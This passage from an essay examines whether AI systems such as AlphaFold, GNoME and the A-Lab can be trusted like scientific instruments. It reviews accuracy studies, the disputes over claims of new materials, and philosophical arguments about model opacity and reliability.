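But the dark clusters are mostly small and contain only 4% of the proteins in the database. Biologists therefore have some clue about most proteins, but it is often slight, because Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues counted a cluster as known even if only part of its structure matched.

### From a query to a possible function

One of their searches began with BPI, a human immune protein that binds to fatty molecules on the surface of certain bacteria. It shows what a match can tell a biologist:

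1. The query was the predicted structure of BPI, whose function biologists already knew.
2. BPI turned out to share a cluster with bacterial proteins. One of them matched it with a TM-score of 0.81, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and scores above about 0.5 usually mean the same overall fold.
3. A search for partial matches found that one end of BPI also resembles YceB, a tube-shaped protein from the bacterium *E. coli*. Biologists suspected that YceB binds fats, but did not know what it was for.
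4. Since BPI binds to molecules in the outer membrane of bacteria, Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues suggested that YceB and its relatives may help to regulate that membrane.

The last step is a hypothesis, because two proteins can evolve similar shapes independently, and even related proteins can have different functions. A biologist could test it by removing the gene for YceB and seeing what happens to the membrane.

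Comparing shapes can also reveal related proteins that a sequence search misses. The human protein AIM2 detects the DNA of invading microbes. A standard sequence search found no similar protein in bacteria, but the search by shape found one in a gut bacterium. AIM2's ancestors may therefore have been sensing DNA long before humans existed.

### Is a prediction an observation?

In X-ray crystallography, experimenters fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein. The electrons in the crystal scatter the rays, and the experimenters use the pattern to calculate a density map, which shows where the electrons are concentrated. They then fit a model of the atoms into the map. The signal comes from the protein they are studying, just as a microscope's signal comes from the specimen.

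AlphaFold infers a protein's shape without such a signal. It uses what it has learned in training, along with a sequence that someone has already read, related sequences and sometimes known structures. It predicts the structure an experimenter would have reported. Jumper and colleagues write that AlphaFold is trained to produce the structure "most likely to appear" in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures.

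If a protein binds to a drug and changes shape, AlphaFold 2 will still predict the same structure, because the sequence is the same. It can sometimes leave the right space for a binding partner that isn't in its input, such as a zinc atom, but only because similar proteins in the archive usually contain one.

A defender of Kohli could point out that crystallographers infer a great deal too. Their detectors don't record all the information needed to calculate a map, so they often take the missing part from a similar known structure. But the measurements can then contradict the structure they started from.

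In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold predictions with density maps calculated from X-ray data. They used the predictions as starting points for the maps and ignored the models that the original experimenters had deposited in the archive, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold. Across 102 maps selected for their high quality, the average correlation with the map was 0.86 for the deposited models and 0.56 for the AlphaFold predictions, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

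Part of the gap came from predictions that were right in detail but slightly distorted overall, or that had domains in the wrong positions. Correcting for this raised AlphaFold's average only to 0.67. Where the predictions and the deposited models disagreed, the X-ray data clearly supported the deposited models, although some biologists had argued that the predictions might be more accurate.

The study also shows how far biologists can rely on the confidence scores. The last row compares pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms, to show how much they normally differ.

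| Confidence score | Median error (Å) | Residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Under 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Two experiments compared | 0.3 | 5% |

The confidence scores are informative, since errors become larger and more common as the scores drop. But even at very high confidence, about one residue in ten is badly placed, twice the rate between two crystal forms of the same protein. An error of 1 Å may not matter for tracing how distant proteins are related, but it might for working out how a drug fits into a pocket.

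Drug designers also need to know the positions of the side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out from the backbone. At least 7% of AlphaFold's side chains were incompatible with the X-ray data, compared with 2% between different crystal forms of the same protein. AlphaFold was no more accurate on the amino acids that the original experimenters had mentioned by name, often because they mattered to the protein's function.

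The sample was small and came from a single six-month period, and 86% of its residues scored above 90, a much higher share than among human proteins generally. The figures for the lower bands are therefore less certain. Crystallographers still use them. Terwilliger (2025) presented the same error table in a December workshop talk, *Using AlphaFold predictions for structure determination*.

Confidence scores may be less reliable where there is no experiment to compare them with. Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues searched the dark clusters with average scores above 90 for pockets where small molecules might bind. About a third of the 1,770 pockets they found covered more than 40% of the protein, which suggested that the protein was not properly folded. They concluded that several of these very confident predictions were probably wrong.

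### Changing shapes and mutations

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, deals with some of these omissions. Users can include DNA, RNA and small molecules, and the model predicts the whole assembly. It starts with atoms in random positions and corrects them step by step, having been trained to remove noise added to known structures. *Discovery of three novel neutralizing antibody epitopes* (2025) compared AlphaFold predictions with a new crystal structure of an antibody attached to a virus protein. AlphaFold 3 placed the antibody correctly, while AlphaFold 2 had put it in the wrong place. *The MODNAP benchmark set* (2026) found that AlphaFold 3 usually places chemically modified pieces of DNA and RNA to within 2 Å.

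Proteins that change shape remain difficult to predict. Kohli lists protein dynamics among the open questions, and the hardest cases are fold-switching proteins, which rearrange their basic structure and so do a different job. For example, one part of the bacterial protein RfaH changes from coils into flat strands when the protein binds to its partners. Perhaps 4–5% of proteins switch folds, according to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026).

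Lee and Porter report a test in which researchers used several versions of AlphaFold to generate about 300,000 structures for 92 fold-switching proteins, which can each take two shapes. Both shapes of each protein had been in the training data, yet the programs predicted the alternative shape for only 35% of the proteins. When the alternative shape had not been in the training data, they predicted it in one case out of seven. Lee and Porter conclude that AlphaFold often predicts second shapes by drawing on structures memorized during training.

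Wayment-Steele and colleagues disagree, arguing that AlphaFold 2 can infer both shapes from evolutionary clues if it receives the related sequences in separate groups. Lee and Porter tested this on a version of AlphaFold 2 trained without the alternative shapes. They gave it the groups of sequences that were supposed to contain the clues, and none of the 1,200 resulting structures matched the experiments. This is fairly strong evidence for Lee and Porter's side, though it concerns only two proteins, and the retrained version may be worse at using such clues. In a broader test, that version did predict 57% of alternative shapes correctly, mostly ones involving small or moderate movements.

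AlphaFold 3 has not solved the problem. *AlphaInterp*, a 2026 study of the model's inner workings, examined 46 pairs of proteins with very similar sequences but regions that fold differently. AlphaFold 3 predicted nearly the same shape for the two regions, with an average difference of 2 Å.

Mutations test the comparison with a microscope more directly. AlphaFold's main source of information about a particular protein is its sequence, so a large enough change in the sequence ought to change the prediction. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tested this on 200 proteins in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*. They replaced between 5% and 70% of the amino acids, choosing substitutions that should do the most damage, such as a large water-attracting amino acid in place of a small water-repelling one.

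AlphaFold 3's predictions hardly changed. With 40% of the amino acids replaced, it still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins on average. With 20% replaced, its average confidence was 0.62, just above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a high-confidence prediction. The predictions of ESMFold, a model that doesn't use alignments of related sequences, changed with far fewer replacements.

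Nobody made the mutated proteins in a laboratory, so the study doesn't show how many of the predictions were wrong. Related proteins in nature often keep the same shape despite large differences in sequence, and some of the mutants might have too. But evolution has filtered out the changes that ruin a protein, while Feldman and colleagues picked changes that were likely to ruin it. They also mutated 15 fold-switching proteins in places where experiments had shown that mutations change the fold, and AlphaFold 3 mostly kept the original shape. Biologists should therefore not take an unchanged prediction as evidence that a mutation leaves a protein's structure unchanged. Kohli's team built a separate system, AlphaMissense, to estimate whether a mutation causes disease.

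### Putting the signal back

Many structural biologists now use AlphaFold together with experiments. Its predictions are often good enough to supply the information that X-ray detectors miss. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) describes cases where predictions worked after every starting structure from the archive had failed. Even an imperfect prediction can be very useful here, because the X-ray data will expose many of its mistakes.

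In *Density-guided AlphaFold reveals unmodeled alternative turn conformations in protein structures*, Zhang, Maddipatla and colleagues go further and use the density map to guide AlphaFold's predictions. Their method produces several possible shapes for the places where a protein chain turns, and keeps those that fit the map. It has found alternative shapes that the experimental data supported but the published models had left out. Unlike ordinary AlphaFold, this version can give different answers for the same sequence when the protein's shape differs between crystals.

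## New materials: predicting which crystals are stable

Kohli also writes that GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), a Google DeepMind system that predicts which crystals are stable, was "like a telescope scanning the sky" and mapped a "constellation" of stable materials. Nobody had made most of the crystals on GNoME's list, whereas most of the proteins whose shapes AlphaFold predicts already exist in living things.

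### The convex hull

GNoME deals with inorganic crystals, such as table salt, whose atoms sit in a pattern that repeats in every direction. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard catalogue of crystals that experimenters have reported, has about 200,000 entries. Chemists could write down billions of other arrangements, but most would break up into other substances. A compound is stable if its atoms can't reach a lower energy by forming something else.

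Suppose two elements, A and B, form one known compound, AB. Chemists measure energies relative to the pure elements, so A and B are both at 0. AB is at −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom. Someone now proposes a new compound, A₃B. Its four atoms could instead separate into two atoms of pure A and two atoms of AB, with an average energy of

(2 × 0 + 2 × (−0.40)) / 4 = −0.20 eV per atom

A crystal of A₃B is therefore stable only if its energy is below −0.20 eV per atom. A candidate at −0.17 is unstable, because separating into A and AB would lower its energy by 0.03 eV per atom. A candidate at −0.22 is a new stable compound, 0.02 eV per atom below the threshold.

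On a graph of energy against composition, a string pulled tight underneath all the points would touch those of the stable substances. Chemists call the line it forms the convex hull, and a candidate's height above that line is its energy above the hull.

Each new stable compound lowers the hull. Before anyone found A₃B, the hull at the composition A₇B was at −0.10, halfway between the value for A and the old value for A₃B. It is now at −0.11, so a crystal of A₇B at −0.105 would have counted as stable then but doesn't now. GNoME's predictions lowered the hull below at least 5,000 crystals previously considered stable, and later predictions could do the same to GNoME's crystals.

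The hull is only a guide to what chemists can make. Diamond is slightly less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it lasts because its atoms can't easily rearrange into graphite. Conversely, a compound on the hull may be impossible to make in practice if every route to it ends at some other substance.

### A loop of prediction and calculation

Chemists can calculate a crystal's energy with density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-chemical method that approximates how the electrons behave. DFT is too slow for checking millions of candidates. As Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) explain in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, GNoME uses a learned model to decide which candidates are worth the calculation:

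1. It generates candidates by taking known crystals and replacing some or all of the atoms of one element with another. This produced more than a billion candidates over the whole project. A second method starts from a chemical formula alone.
2. A graph network, a neural network that treats the crystal as a web of linked atoms, predicts each candidate's energy. It links atoms that are less than 4 Å apart and repeatedly updates its description of each atom using the atom's neighbours.
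3. GNoME compares the predicted energy with the hull and discards candidates that are more than 0.05 eV per atom above it.
4. DFT calculates the energies of the most promising candidates that are left, after moving the atoms until they settle.
5. The results become new training data for the network, and the stable crystals become starting points for more candidates.

Merchant and colleagues repeated this loop six times. At the start, fewer than 6% of the structures that the network selected were stable according to DFT. By the end, more than 80% were. For candidates that began as a formula alone, the share rose from under 3% to 33%.

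GNoME found 2.2 million structures below the hull of the earlier databases. Many competed with each other, and 381,000 remained once the hull included them all. Researchers had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals, most of them also from calculations. Google DeepMind announced the result as *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), and Kohli estimates that it was equivalent to 800 years of scientific progress.

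### How far the energies can be trusted

The final network's predictions differed from DFT by 0.011 eV per atom on average. The margins in the A₃B example, 0.02 and 0.03 eV, are two to three times as large, so the network would usually put both candidates on the right side of the hull. The first version, with an average error of 0.021 eV, would have misplaced them much more often. But the network didn't have to get every case right. The unstable candidate at −0.17 eV would also have passed the filter, and DFT would then have rejected it.

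But this error only measures how closely the network's predictions match DFT. The network was trained only on calculated energies, so the loop could bring its predictions closer to DFT without bringing them closer to the energies of real crystals.

DFT calculations are sometimes wrong. The standard calculation puts LaMnO₃, an oxide of lanthanum and manganese, 0.12 eV per atom above the hull, although chemists have made it many times. If a known compound's calculated energy is too high, the hull is too high as well, and a nearby candidate can look stable when it isn't.

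Merchant and colleagues checked some of their results with a more accurate form of DFT, and 84% of the new compounds of two or three elements still came out stable. They also compared their predictions with experiments. GNoME started from databases as they were in 2021, and other researchers had made more crystals since then. It had independently predicted 736 of the structures in the ICSD. This is good evidence that the method can find real crystals, but it doesn't give a success rate, because chemists seldom publish their failures and nobody knows how many of the other predicted crystals they had tried to make.

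### Are the predictions new and useful?

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, experimental materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, went through part of GNoME's list by hand. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), they report "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once.

Their main objection is that DFT, which models a small block of atoms at absolute zero, gives every atom a definite place. In a real furnace, similar elements usually mix at random over the same places in the crystal, which chemists call disorder. GNoME's list includes TbSmSeO₂, for example, with terbium and samarium in separate positions. Cheetham and Seshadri consider it virtually certain that two elements so alike would mix. The result would then have the same structure as a known compound that contains lanthanum in place of both.

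A rough calculation shows why heat favours mixing. When two elements share sites equally, random mixing lowers the free energy (the quantity that determines stability at a given temperature) by *kT* ln 2 per shared site, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At 1,000 °C this is about 0.076 eV. Two in every five atoms of TbSmSeO₂ occupy such sites, so mixing lowers the free energy by about 0.03 eV per atom. That is larger than the stable candidate's margin in the A₃B example, and keeping two nearly identical elements apart is unlikely to lower the energy by as much.

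Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random from the full list of 384,870 and found a known structure that matched each one. The known structure usually had higher symmetry, because GNoME's entries put similar atoms in an artificial order. More than 18,000 entries contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in tiny amounts. For example, a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of the longest-lived form of actinium.

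They also objected to the word "material", which chemists usually reserve for a compound with some demonstrated use. In their view, GNoME had produced "a list of proposed compounds". But they thought its overall compositions were credible and the underlying approach was sound. They expected that the list contained some strikingly new compounds, although they had yet to find one.

404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* reports that Google DeepMind replied that it stood by all the paper's claims and that using known structures with different elements was part of the design. The company's statement also referred to "candidate materials", which is more cautious than the title of its announcement.

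Later work supported the objection about disorder. Johannes Margraf, a chemist at the University of Bayreuth, and colleagues trained a model on experimental crystals to predict whether a compound would be disordered. According to a 2025 feature in Nature, the model predicted that 80–84% of GNoME's stable compounds would be disordered. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of GNoME's creators, accepted that many probably would be, and described the system as a signpost to compounds that deserve further study. The feature also reports that GNoME's structures helped chemists make several previously unknown caesium compounds.

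### The A-Lab

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, at first seemed to show that materials predicted this way could be made quickly. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described it in a *Nature* paper now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. Its targets were compounds on or very near the hull in the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, and the team cross-checked them against Google DeepMind's data.

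Machine-learning models trained on published recipes proposed which powders to mix and a temperature for heating them. Robots mixed and heated the powders, ground up the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays into a series of peaks that depend on its structure. Other machine-learning models then identified the compounds from the peaks. If the target made up less than half of the product, the A-Lab tried another recipe. The original paper reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

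In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues from Princeton and University College London re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data, including data for two compounds the team had made with human help. They concluded that none of the 43 compounds was new. About two-thirds were probably already-known, disordered versions of the ordered compounds the A-Lab was trying to make. In other cases, a mixture of known compounds explained the X-ray peaks better.

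An ordered crystal often produces extra peaks that its disordered version lacks. If those peaks are missing, an ordered model may still fit the rest of the data, but it isn't needed to explain them. Leeman and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who claims a new material has to show both that the data match the target well and that known materials can't explain them equally well.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, first replied in December 2023. He defended the results but conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality" analysis of the X-ray data, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. He later told Nature that chemists normally count a disordered version of a predicted compound as a success.

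The paper's original title included the phrase "novel materials". In a formal *Author Correction*, which the journal published in 2026, Szymanski and colleagues explain that by "new" they meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also reanalysed the X-ray data by hand, and reviewers checked this work. The reanalysis confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. They dropped another compound because it had been in the training data by mistake.

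The corrected result is 36 out of 57 targets, or 63%, including partly disordered versions. The A-Lab may well have made most of these 36 materials, but the correction withdraws the claim that mattered most for discovery, that they were new. Leeman and colleagues could accept many of the 36 syntheses as successful and still say that chemists already knew the products.

Szymanski and colleagues attribute 11 of the 17 failures to reactions that were too slow, and three to errors in the calculations. They saw no clear link between a target's calculated stability and whether the A-Lab made it, though all the targets were close to the hull. Only 30% of the 353 recipes worked, so finding out how to make a compound is a large part of the work, even when it can be made.

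Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the A-Lab is still running and now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. People still set the direction of its research and verify the results.

### Testing predictions in the laboratory

*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of database predictions. The University of Florida team tried to make 34 three-element compounds from public databases rather than from GNoME's own list. They melted the elements together with an electric arc and examined the products with X-rays.

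Only eight of the 34 targets formed a predicted structure or another ordered structure with the same composition. Chemists had already reported three of these eight. Under the strictest standard, which requires an ordered compound with a composition that nobody had reported, the experiment produced three new materials: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Ten targets formed disordered versions of the predicted crystal, although X-rays couldn't distinguish order from disorder for three of them. Eleven separated into several substances, mostly known ones.

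The databases' predictions often conflicted. Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. The team selected GdPt₂Ge from one database, but it formed with the structure that another had predicted.

Di Gianluca and colleagues also review earlier tests, whose results vary widely. Gautier and colleagues searched one well-understood chemical family, Narayan and colleagues looked for sulfides and selenides, and Montoya and colleagues tried oxides.

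| Test | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gautier | 16 | 15 formed as predicted |
| Narayan | 15 | None formed |
| Montoya | 6 | New compounds in one case, but not the predicted ones |
| A-Lab, corrected | 57 | 36 formed, counting disordered versions |
| Di Gianluca | 34 | 8 formed, 3 of them new materials |

These rates aren't directly comparable because the groups used different methods and definitions of success. Still, Gautier's result shows that predictions can be very reliable when researchers choose the targets well. The six purest products in that study were at least 0.13 eV per atom below the hull, a much safer margin than the 0.02 eV in the A₃B example.

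The Florida team found three criteria that all its successes met. Eleven targets were below the hull in one particular database, had a low predicted chance of disorder and had a structure that small vibrations would not destabilise. Eight of these 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. The team worked out the criteria after seeing the results, so they need testing on new compounds. Two of the criteria rely on learned models, so AI may also help to filter out the many weak candidates.

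Another group trained a model to estimate directly whether chemists could make a compound. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) reports success with 44% of its candidates, but most of those had the same structure as a known compound. In an earlier attempt, a version that used only the chemical formula picked nine candidates, and none formed.

### Finding a crystal and proposing one

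AI differs most from a telescope in that the materials it predicts may not exist. Jupiter's moons were in orbit before Galileo looked at them, but a crystal on GNoME's list may never have existed anywhere, and perhaps never will. Kohli seems to recognise this when he writes that in materials science "what we need may not yet exist", and that AI will help people to "conjure new matter".

A defender of Kohli could answer that GNoME reveals which crystals can exist, because whether A₃B would be stable is a fact about nature even if no one computes it. That is a reasonable description of GNoME's purpose, but to serve that purpose, it should be right about most of the crystals it predicts. The disorder estimate suggests that much of what it predicts is wrong in detail, and the public databases often differ on where the boundary between stable and unstable crystals lies.

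The defender could add that telescopes produce candidates too. NASA's Kepler telescope recorded small, regular dips in the brightness of stars. A planet passing in front of a star can cause such a dip, but so can two stars eclipsing each other, so astronomers listed thousands of "planet candidates" and then checked them by other means. Kohli says much the same about GNoME, whose best candidates "must also be synthesized and tested".

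This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an instrument's results must be final, but the two kinds of candidate rest on different evidence. A Kepler candidate begins with light from a particular star, and something dimmed that light even if it wasn't a planet. GNoME calculates its candidates without any signal from the crystal, because there is no crystal to measure.

A crystal is also harder to rule out than a planet, because if one recipe fails, another might work. After failing to make some compounds, the A-Lab team made two of them just by regrinding the powders and heating them to higher temperatures.

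GNoME is more like the calculation that led to the discovery of Neptune. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found it. GNoME similarly predicts which crystals should be stable, and researchers then need a furnace to make them and an X-ray machine to check what they made. Its output is best described as a list of hypotheses, which are useful because each specifies a composition and structure precisely enough for an experiment to contradict it. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats a computed candidate, a completed synthesis and a confirmed identity as separate results, and GNoME provides only the first.

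Of the AI systems discussed here, the A-Lab's software for reading X-ray data most resembles a telescope, because its input came from a real powder. This software was also central to the dispute. It compared the measurements with calculated structures in which every atom had its own place, so it could misidentify as new a known, disordered compound, in which different elements share the same positions. The chemist Susan Latturner told Chemistry World that until AI systems learn to handle such mixing, "a knowledgeable human is needed" to determine what a laboratory has made.

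## Whether a learned model can be trusted as instruments are

A nurse who reads a thermometer doesn't usually measure the patient's temperature again by another method. Scientists would often like to use learned models in the same way, because nobody can check hundreds of millions of protein structures one at a time. If AI is an instrument, whatever justifies relying on a thermometer or a simulation should also justify relying on a learned model, but Duede argues that it doesn't.

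### Duede's argument

Duede thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on learned models, and asks what kind of justification they have. The argument goes through the familiar kinds and rejects each of them:

1. Premise: test scores alone do not justify relying on a learned model.
2. Premise: no physical process ties the model's output to the world, as one does in a Geiger counter.
3. Premise: nobody knows the principles the model works by, as people know those of a simulation.
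4. Premise: nobody can examine the model's reasons, as people can examine an expert's.
5. Conclusion: whatever justifies relying on a learned model is a new kind of justification.

Because this is an argument by elimination, it fails if any premise is false or if the list leaves out a familiar kind of justification. It also applies only when scientists treat a model's output itself as a claim about the world. Duede exempts cases where they can verify the output independently, since it then doesn't matter how the model arrived at it.

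The premises about test scores, working principles and reasons all depend partly on opacity. A system is opaque when its users cannot know or check the steps that matter to how it produced its output. The premise about physical processes doesn't depend on opacity, because it concerns only what causes the output. Humphreys defined opacity in 2009 as relative to a person and a time, so a process can be opaque to its users but clear to its makers. A company can make a model opaque to outsiders by keeping it secret, but a large neural network is usually opaque to everyone, including the people who trained it.

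### Is a good track record enough?

Developers usually hold back part of their data during training and then test the model on it. Duede argues that a high score on these unseen cases, though it looks like a good track record, isn't enough to justify trusting the model. The same training procedure can produce many models with equally good scores that may behave very differently in use, a problem known as underspecification. Because the models are opaque, it is hard to tell which of them to discard.

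Real data also often have fat tails, meaning that extreme cases are much more common than in a bell curve. Suppose developers test a model on 10,000 cases, and scientists then use it on a million. If the sizes of the cases follow a bell curve, the largest test case will be about 4 standard deviations above average and the largest case in use about 5, so the test will have covered most of the range. If instead the chance of a case larger than *x* is 1/*x*², the largest test case will be around 100 and the largest in use around 1,000, so scientists will be using the model on cases up to ten times as large as any in the test.

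Some philosophers are more willing to rely on track records. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) sets out Ernest Sosa's account of instruments, which has two conditions. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and its user must have some non-arbitrary ground for assuming that it is, such as having repeatedly seen it give good results or having heard from others that it works. Most people trust thermometers on grounds like these alone.

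Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, defends a similar position called computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if a reliable process produced it, even if they can't follow the steps. Durán looks for three kinds of evidence that the process is reliable:

- *Technical performance*, such as high accuracy and well-tested code.
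- *Scientific practice*, which includes whether the algorithm implements concepts and theories that scientists have reason to accept.
- *Social scrutiny*, such as debate, replication and clinical trials.

Durán's own examples support Duede's premise that high test scores alone are not enough to justify trusting a model. In 2016 and 2017 Wu and Zhang reported a neural network that could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces with about 95% accuracy. Durán thinks nobody should have relied on it, because no theory of crime connected the faces to the verdicts and the high score was almost the only evidence in its favour. He and Duede still disagree about whether the other evidence needed is of a familiar kind.

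### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys raised a difficulty for reliabilism in a 2020 lecture. A face-recognition program might identify thousands of suspects correctly and then place an innocent person at the scene of a murder. One mistake hardly changes the success rate, but Humphreys thinks it can be serious enough to justify no longer calling the program reliable.

Durán's real example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software came from the earlier Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The Ariane 5 flew differently, and a number representing its horizontal velocity was too large for the 16 bits the program had set aside for it.

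Durán's reply depends on the kind of error:

- If the error doesn't recur when people run the algorithm again under similar conditions, they can put it down to bad luck and go on relying on the algorithm.
- If conditions have changed, as when people began wearing face masks in the pandemic, they should suspend their reliance until the old conditions return or someone adapts the algorithm.
- If they were relying on the wrong evidence, as with the criminal faces, they should replace it with better evidence.
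- If nobody had thought of the relevant evidence, other people's scrutiny has to make up for it. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Her doctors could have caught the mistake by checking her medical history.

The advice to rerun an algorithm doesn't help much with learned models, because a model with fixed parameters will usually repeat the same mistake, however unusual the case. The rest of the advice is sensible, but most of it is about how to respond to an error that has already happened. Durán admits that these conditions probably won't cover every case, and points out that rare errors are a problem for any account of when to rely on algorithms.

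Physical instruments can also have rare, serious failures. Ice can block an aircraft's airspeed sensor, for example, which can be disastrous. But engineers know about this danger, so they heat the sensor. With a learned model, people often discover the danger only after the model has made a mistake.

### Causes and the early telescope

Astronomers were right to rely on the early telescope before anyone had a good theory of lenses, so opacity alone doesn't make reliance unjustified. Duede accepts this, because the telescope works by a physical process. A learned model also runs on a physical machine, but any other computer, or in principle a person with a pencil, would produce the same output. The output depends on the learned function, and no law of nature guarantees that this function matches the world.

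This premise seems too strong for models that process measurements. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) discusses the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes that produced the first direct image of a black hole's shadow. Its measurements are so sparse that many very different images would fit them. To produce a single image, an algorithm has to add assumptions, such as how smooth the image should be. Some astronomers regard these algorithms as part of the telescope. The radio waves still help cause the image, even though much of the process is calculation, and the same can be true when a learned model does the calculation.

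A causal chain from an object to a model's output is not enough to make the model trustworthy, however, because the output may depend on something other than the object. Durán recalls an image classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies. Light travelled from the animal to the camera, just as it travels from Jupiter to a telescope, but the classifier relied on snow in the background, so it could mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf. The mercury in a thermometer expands because it is warm, not because of something that happened to accompany warmth when people calibrated the thermometer.

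The premise is therefore more convincing in a weaker form. A model that processes measurements is physically connected to the world, but its users often don't know which features of the world its output depends on. In that form, it is better treated as part of the premise about working principles than as a separate one.

### Opacity in simulations and in networks

Humphreys first used the idea of opacity to describe computer simulations, which have too many steps for a person to check. He traced the problem to speed, since a person could in principle examine every step if the computation were slowed down enough. The philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss replied in 2009 that simulations need no new philosophy, because people can still interpret both the equations and the procedure for solving them. Duede largely agrees with them.

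Slowing down a neural network doesn't help in the same way. In the simulation of a cooling cup of coffee, each step calculates how many degrees the coffee loses in a minute, and a physicist can explain why. In a slowed-down network, a person might see the computer multiply 0.37 by −1.2 and add the result to a running total. The person can check the arithmetic but may not know what 0.37 stands for or why it is multiplied by −1.2.

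The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. People may know what rule an algorithm follows as a whole, how the code carries out that rule, or what happened when a particular computer ran the program. Watching a network compute step by step shows only what happened in that run. Duede argues that scientists also need the other two kinds of transparency before they can say where a model applies and where it will fail.

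But simulations are not always as transparent as Duede's contrast suggests. Doboszewski and Elder argue that simulations of the hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way are opaque, because astrophysicists don't fully understand why the simulations succeed in some respects and fail in others. They think this is a more serious problem for black hole imaging than the opacity of machine learning, since a model trained on these simulations could inherit their faults. Duede's premise is therefore quite convincing when the comparison is with simple simulations, but less so with the complex ones scientists often use.

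Researchers have made progress in interpreting networks since Duede wrote, which might eventually remove part of the problem. Duede doubted that networks contain general rules that people could understand. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) adds that even a perfect explanation of a model wouldn't establish how the phenomenon works, because two models with different structures can produce identical outputs. An explanation can still be very useful for deciding whether to rely on a model, even if it doesn't explain the phenomenon. Anyone who learned that the wolf classifier was responding to snow would stop using it.

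### Can a model be trusted like an expert?

Scientists rely on other people's expertise all the time. Duede gives the example of a mathematician who tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist can't follow the proof, but knows the mathematician is well regarded and the proof has passed peer review. The physicist therefore has good reasons to believe that there are good reasons for the theorem. These are enough only because a proof exists that another mathematician could examine.

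Duede can accept that learned models might have reasons, because nobody can examine those reasons directly. Researchers can change the input slightly and see how the output changes, but they still have to guess what the model was responding to. They wouldn't normally evaluate a colleague's claim by guessing the argument behind it from the colleague's answers to other questions.

Duede may overstate how transparent experts are. An experienced radiologist can often recognise a tumour without being able to say exactly how, and other doctors rely on the diagnosis partly because the radiologist has usually been right. Still, those doctors can ask the radiologist to point to the part of the scan that matters, and a discussion may change either side's mind.

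The premise also doesn't cover systems whose output includes its own justification. For example, the Lean software checks AlphaProof's proofs, so people can accept a theorem without knowing how the neural network found the proof. Duede would presumably count this as independent verification, which the argument exempts.

### Relying on the checks around a model

Duede's list may underrate one familiar kind of justification, independent verification. *Of Opaque Oracles*, a paper forthcoming in the philosophy journal Synthese, argues that relying on opaque AI raises no new problems for the theory of how people depend on one another for knowledge. It replies to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who worries that scientists using an opaque network have nobody they could trust to understand everything it has learned. The paper's counterexample is AlphaFold 2, which biologists rely on even though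 nobody has that understanding.

In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Rathkopf (2025) explains how it could be reasonable to rely on generative models, which produce complex outputs such as protein structures or weather maps. These models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are errors that come from the generating process and not from mistakes in the data. For example, medical imaging models have added a fracture-like line to an image of an unbroken bone.

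Rathkopf thinks hallucinations are inevitable. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible protein sequences of just 100 amino acids, so no training set could show a model the right output for all of them. Scientists should therefore ask whether their whole workflow is reliable, rather than the model alone. That workflow includes the steps where they use what they already know about the subject to reject or qualify bad outputs. AlphaFold's confidence scores, for instance, help biologists decide which predictions to use.

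A simple calculation in Iizuka's paper, which is about chatbots, shows how much a good filter can achieve. Suppose a fraction *a* of a system's outputs are true, and its user correctly recognises both truths and falsehoods with probability *b*. The chance that an output the user accepts is true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

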